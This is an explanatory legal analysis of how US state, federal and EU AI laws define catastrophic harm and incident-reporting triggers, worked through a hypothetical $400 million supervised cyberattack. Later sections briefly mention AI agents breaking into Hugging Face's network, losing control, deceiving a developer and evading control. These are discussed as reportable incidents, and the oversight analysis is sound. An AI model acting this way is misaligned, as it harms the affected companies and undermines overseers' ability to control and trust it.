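New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) centered on "critical harm," which it defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, wording also used in SB 1047. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted "with no meaningful human intervention"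 and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

An earlier print of New York's bill covered models that acted with "limited human intervention," so New York seems to have narrowed this phrase a few months before California did. California's drafters may have combined New York's "no meaningful" with the three nouns from SB 1047.

New York's list of crimes was much longer than California's. It covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including arson and reckless manslaughter. It also covered "aiding and abetting" such a crime, which fits awkwardly with the words "no meaningful human intervention," since a model that aids a criminal is usually helping a human. The drafters may have thought that a criminal could benefit from a model's work without intervening in it, and a judge who agreed could have applied the Act to some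 attacks for which a human was responsible.

The biggest difference from SB 53 was a rule about harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor." This harm didn't count against the developer unless three things were true:

- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities";
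- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Judges would have turned directly to injury law to interpret "substantial factor", which SB 53's wording doesn't lead them to do. The word "probable" would have caused more trouble. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and one in ten million would attempt a serious cyberattack with it. The developer should expect about ten attackers, so an attack is probable if a court considers all the users, but very improbable if it considers only the man who attacked the payments company.

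For rarer crimes, the developer would have a good argument on either view. If only one user in a billion would try to make a nerve agent, there is roughly a 10 percent chance that any of the 100 million users will try. A 10 percent chance of an attempted mass killing would alarm most people, but few would call the attempt probable. A strict reading of this rule would have excluded many of the unlikely disasters that the Act was meant to prevent.

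The attack on the payments company wouldn't have been a critical harm, because the loss was too small and the man intervened at every step. But large developers also had to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours, and these included several lesser events if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." One was "unauthorized use of a frontier model," and another was a critical failure of the developer's controls. The man presumably broke the developer's terms of use and may have got past its safety filters.

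New York would still have had to show that the attack revealed an increased risk of critical harm. Its best argument would have been that a model able to do $400 million of damage under supervision might soon do $1 billion alone. That inference seems reasonable for a model that wrote and ran all the code, but weaker if the man often had to correct it.

The answer mattered more than it does in California because the Act barred a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

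### What survived the amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also drops the words "materially enabled," the longer list of crimes, the rule on intervening humans and the list of lesser safety incidents. Without that last list, New York, like California, probably wouldn't require a report of the $400 million attack.

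The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amendment also removed the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. Cooley lists an annual outside audit among the removed provisions too, but the version that passed in June 2025 did not require one.

Under one surviving clause, a large developer can still assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This is much weaker than the deleted rule because it allows the argument without telling a judge how to treat it. The clause also has little effect because the law, like SB 53, doesn't penalize the harm itself.

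A developer might argue that New York courts should keep using the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests because they are familiar from injury law. The state could answer that legislators deleted them. Neither argument is especially strong, because legislators seem to have mainly wanted to match California and may not have thought much about what each deleted phrase did.

New York may also get an official interpretation of "materially contribute" before California does. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write regulations, a power Cooley notes is absent from SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the office may impose additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers about supervised cyberattacks, though a developer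 would probably object that the office was restoring a duty legislators had removed.

New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. This leaves developers much less time to decide whether a model's contribution was material.

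### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework from January 1, 2028, and to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. One of those rules requires a company to explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, so an auditor may be the first outsider to ask what the company thinks "materially contribute" means. The auditor could notice, for example, that the company had left out every case in which its model would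 be only a partial cause.

The audit doesn't directly cover the separate section on incident reports. An auditor who learned about the $400 million attack could check whether the company had followed its own process for identifying incidents, but wouldn't necessarily decide whether the attack was reportable. Illinois requires developers to send incident reports to both the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General, so the official who can sue sees them immediately. It also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

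The three states use the same words, but the same definition can produce different results because their criminal laws differ. All three definitions refer to "assault." In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone, even if it fails. In New York, it generally requires an actual injury. In Illinois, it means making someone reasonably fear being hit, and hitting them is a separate crime called battery. If a model acting alone injured 60 people in Illinois, its developer could argue that the model's conduct was battery, which the definition doesn't list. A judge would probably reject that argument as too clever.

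### The FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a federal version on July 23, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill is H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps "materially contribute," the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and the public-information exclusion. In the weapons category, it replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds a "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons.

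Without "expert-level", the test is whether people could get the help elsewhere, regardless of how skilled it was. This probably makes the category broader, since most advice about a user's own problem isn't publicly available. If a model corrects the spelling in an attacker's private notes, for example, nobody else has published that correction. Excluding such trivial help would then depend more on the words "materially contribute".

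The new wording also creates a problem that the sponsors may not have intended. If anyone can use a chatbot for free, its developer could argue that the chatbot's help is itself publicly available. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the test as help "not otherwise publicly available," which makes much more sense because "otherwise" refers to sources other than the model in question. But this part of the bill omits that word.

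Even with "otherwise," a developer could point to a competitor's chatbot as another source of the same help. The public-information exclusion doesn't count foundation models as public sources, but the weapons category has no such limit. A court would probably read the two parts together and disregard the competitor's chatbot, because counting it would bring back the excuse that the exclusion removes. For cyberattacks, a court would also have to decide whether a hacking kit sold on a criminal forum is publicly available.

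Adding cyber weapons matters most for the attack on the payments company. Under the federal bill, helping to develop or release a cyber weapon counts no matter how closely a human supervises the model, so the man's supervision no longer excludes the attack. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon," but code that destroys a company's records seems like a fair example.

The federal bill keeps a human-oversight clause for cyberattacks and crimes that a model carries out, but it drops the word "supervision." Someone who gives a model a task and checks the results the next morning has arguably supervised it without overseeing or intervening. Without that word, the person's involvement would be less likely to exclude an attack from the clause.

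A loss of $400 million is still too small to meet the definition by itself. But a developer would have to include supervised cyberattacks in its risk assessments if they could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage. It might also have to report this attack as harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk," if that phrase is read more loosely to include harm below the full threshold. That argument fails in California, whatever the size of the loss, because the state's definition doesn't cover closely supervised cyberattacks.

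The bill changes two other reporting categories more clearly. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified as a loss of control. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

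The definition would also affect when the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. The Secretary could do so if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A risk can be present for years without any disaster being close, so the word "imminent" adds very little to the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully violated a suspension order could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer fighting such an order would have a strong reason to argue for a narrow reading of "materially contribute," and a judge might be more sympathetic than in a dispute over a missing report.

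The FRONTIER Act would also displace much of the state legislation. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" could be read to spare existing laws, but the summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so California could probably still bring a case like its November lawsuit against OpenAI.

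Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader proposal in June, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

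Neither has become law. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### "Directly or indirectly" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses a much looser causal test for incident reports. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

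- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies must report these incidents if they provide a general-purpose model with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

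The European definition has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, no exclusion for public information, and no test of whether a human was supervising. The attack on the payments company would therefore probably qualify, since $400 million is serious harm to property by ordinary standards. It would probably qualify even if the model worked normally and the man was to blame, because the Act covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and the word "indirectly" can include cases where a human decision came between the model's output and the harm.

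The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the first report. They run from the time a company learns that its model was involved:

| Result | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
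| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer would have 15 days to report the $400 million loss as property damage, but perhaps only five if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the attack permanently disabled a payment network that many people depended on, the deadline could be two days.

Under the Code, a reasonably likely causal link is enough to trigger an initial report, and the company can investigate further before it files a final report. This avoids much of the circularity that Arnold and Llerena criticized in the American laws.

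Official guidance on "indirectly" is limited. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. The doctor makes the final decision, but the system still indirectly leads to the injury. That guidance covers high-risk AI systems, such as medical tools, rather than general-purpose models, so it is only an analogy. The example is also quite different from a criminal getting the help he asked for, because the doctor is misled by the system's error.

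The European test could cover very small contributions. If a model translated a delivery form for a poisoner who couldn't otherwise have read it, the translation literally, if indirectly, led to the deaths. An American developer could cite the word "materially" as a reason to exclude that case, while a European developer would have to argue that "leads to" doesn't cover such a remote connection.

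The wordings give these results for the attack on the payments company:

| Law or bill | Link between model and harm | Can supervision take a cyberattack outside it? | Would the developer have to report the $400 million attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | "materially contribute" | Yes | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | Yes for critical harm, but not for every safety incident | Possibly |
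| FRONTIER Act | "materially contribute" | Not if the model helps with a cyber weapon | Only on the looser reading of "materialization" |
| EU AI Act | "directly or indirectly leads to" | No | Probably |

### Proposals after the Hugging Face breach

Most proposals made after the breach would require companies to report or act earlier. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August. Arnold and Llerena had already argued that a reporting law should apply before harm occurs.

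Their case is persuasive because the amount of harm often depends on luck. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's and a patient had died, SB 53 would have required a report, though OpenAI's mistakes would have been the same. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they can learn almost as much about a faulty procedure from a near miss as from a collision.

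The FRONTIER Act would adopt this approach for stolen weights and loss of control. But it keeps California's wording for deception, so a model that deceived its developer without escaping control would be reportable only if the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk."

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced on December 7, would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. It would lower the casualty and computing thresholds and place outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to Mowshowitz. Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, is a cosponsor.

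Lowering the casualty threshold to one death or serious injury would make many more events large enough to count, but it wouldn't by itself cover the attack on the payments company, which hurt nobody. Even if the attack had killed someone, the developer could still point to the man's supervision unless the bill also changed the human-oversight clause.

Embedded evaluators might do more than either change, because they would be present while a company is still testing a model, whereas an Illinois auditor would normally visit once a year. They could see how the company interprets "materially contribute" and question that interpretation before the company publishes anything.

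AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, as a catastrophic risk. The other risks in SB 53 all end in deaths, injuries or lost property. For this one, a regulator could measure how much of a company's research its models were doing, without asking whether the models had contributed to anyone's death.

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, goes further. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of computing power that companies can spend on AI research and development, delay their use of new models for that work, and possibly limit how fast capabilities advance. Rules like these avoid the causation problem almost entirely, because a company either exceeds a computing limit or doesn't. However, they restrict safe research along with dangerous research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but would not have endorsed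 one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

### The case for narrow triggers

Broad reporting rules can produce more reports than a regulator can use. If a company closed 20,000 accounts a month for attempted fraud or hacking, and one in 50 of those users had already done some damage, a rule covering every such case would require 400 reports a month. A small state office could easily miss a report about a model that had begun to evade its developer's control. The Business Software Alliance made a similar point in 2025 when it objected to requiring reports of an employee's accidental access to a model's weights.

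Companies might also look less carefully for misuse. Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer learns about an incident, so a company that monitors its users closely will have more to report than one that barely checks. A regulator who treats a large number of reports as a sign of danger would punish the more careful company. Keeping reports confidential reduces this problem, but a company may still worry that the Attorney General will use them in a lawsuit.

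Fast reporting also has a drawback, because a report due within 72 hours may contain guesses that turn out to be wrong. Hugging Face first disclosed the July breach without naming whose agents were responsible. New York and Illinois let developers amend their reports, which is sensible as long as officials don't treat the first version as an admission of fault.

These objections are strongest when a definition leads to serious consequences. A confidential two-page report takes a large company a few hours, so requiring one is reasonable even when the model's contribution is uncertain. An order to shut down a model that millions of people use could cost billions of dollars, so a government should need much better evidence before issuing one. The FRONTIER Act partly makes this distinction by requiring reports of stolen weights and loss of control without proof of catastrophic risk.

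It doesn't do the same for misuse by customers, so it is still unclear whether the $400 million attack would count under the bill. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to report any cyberattack that does more than, say, $100 million in damage if their model wrote or ran the code. The developer would have to check its logs and estimate the loss, but nobody would have to decide whether the attacker's supervision of the model was meaningful.
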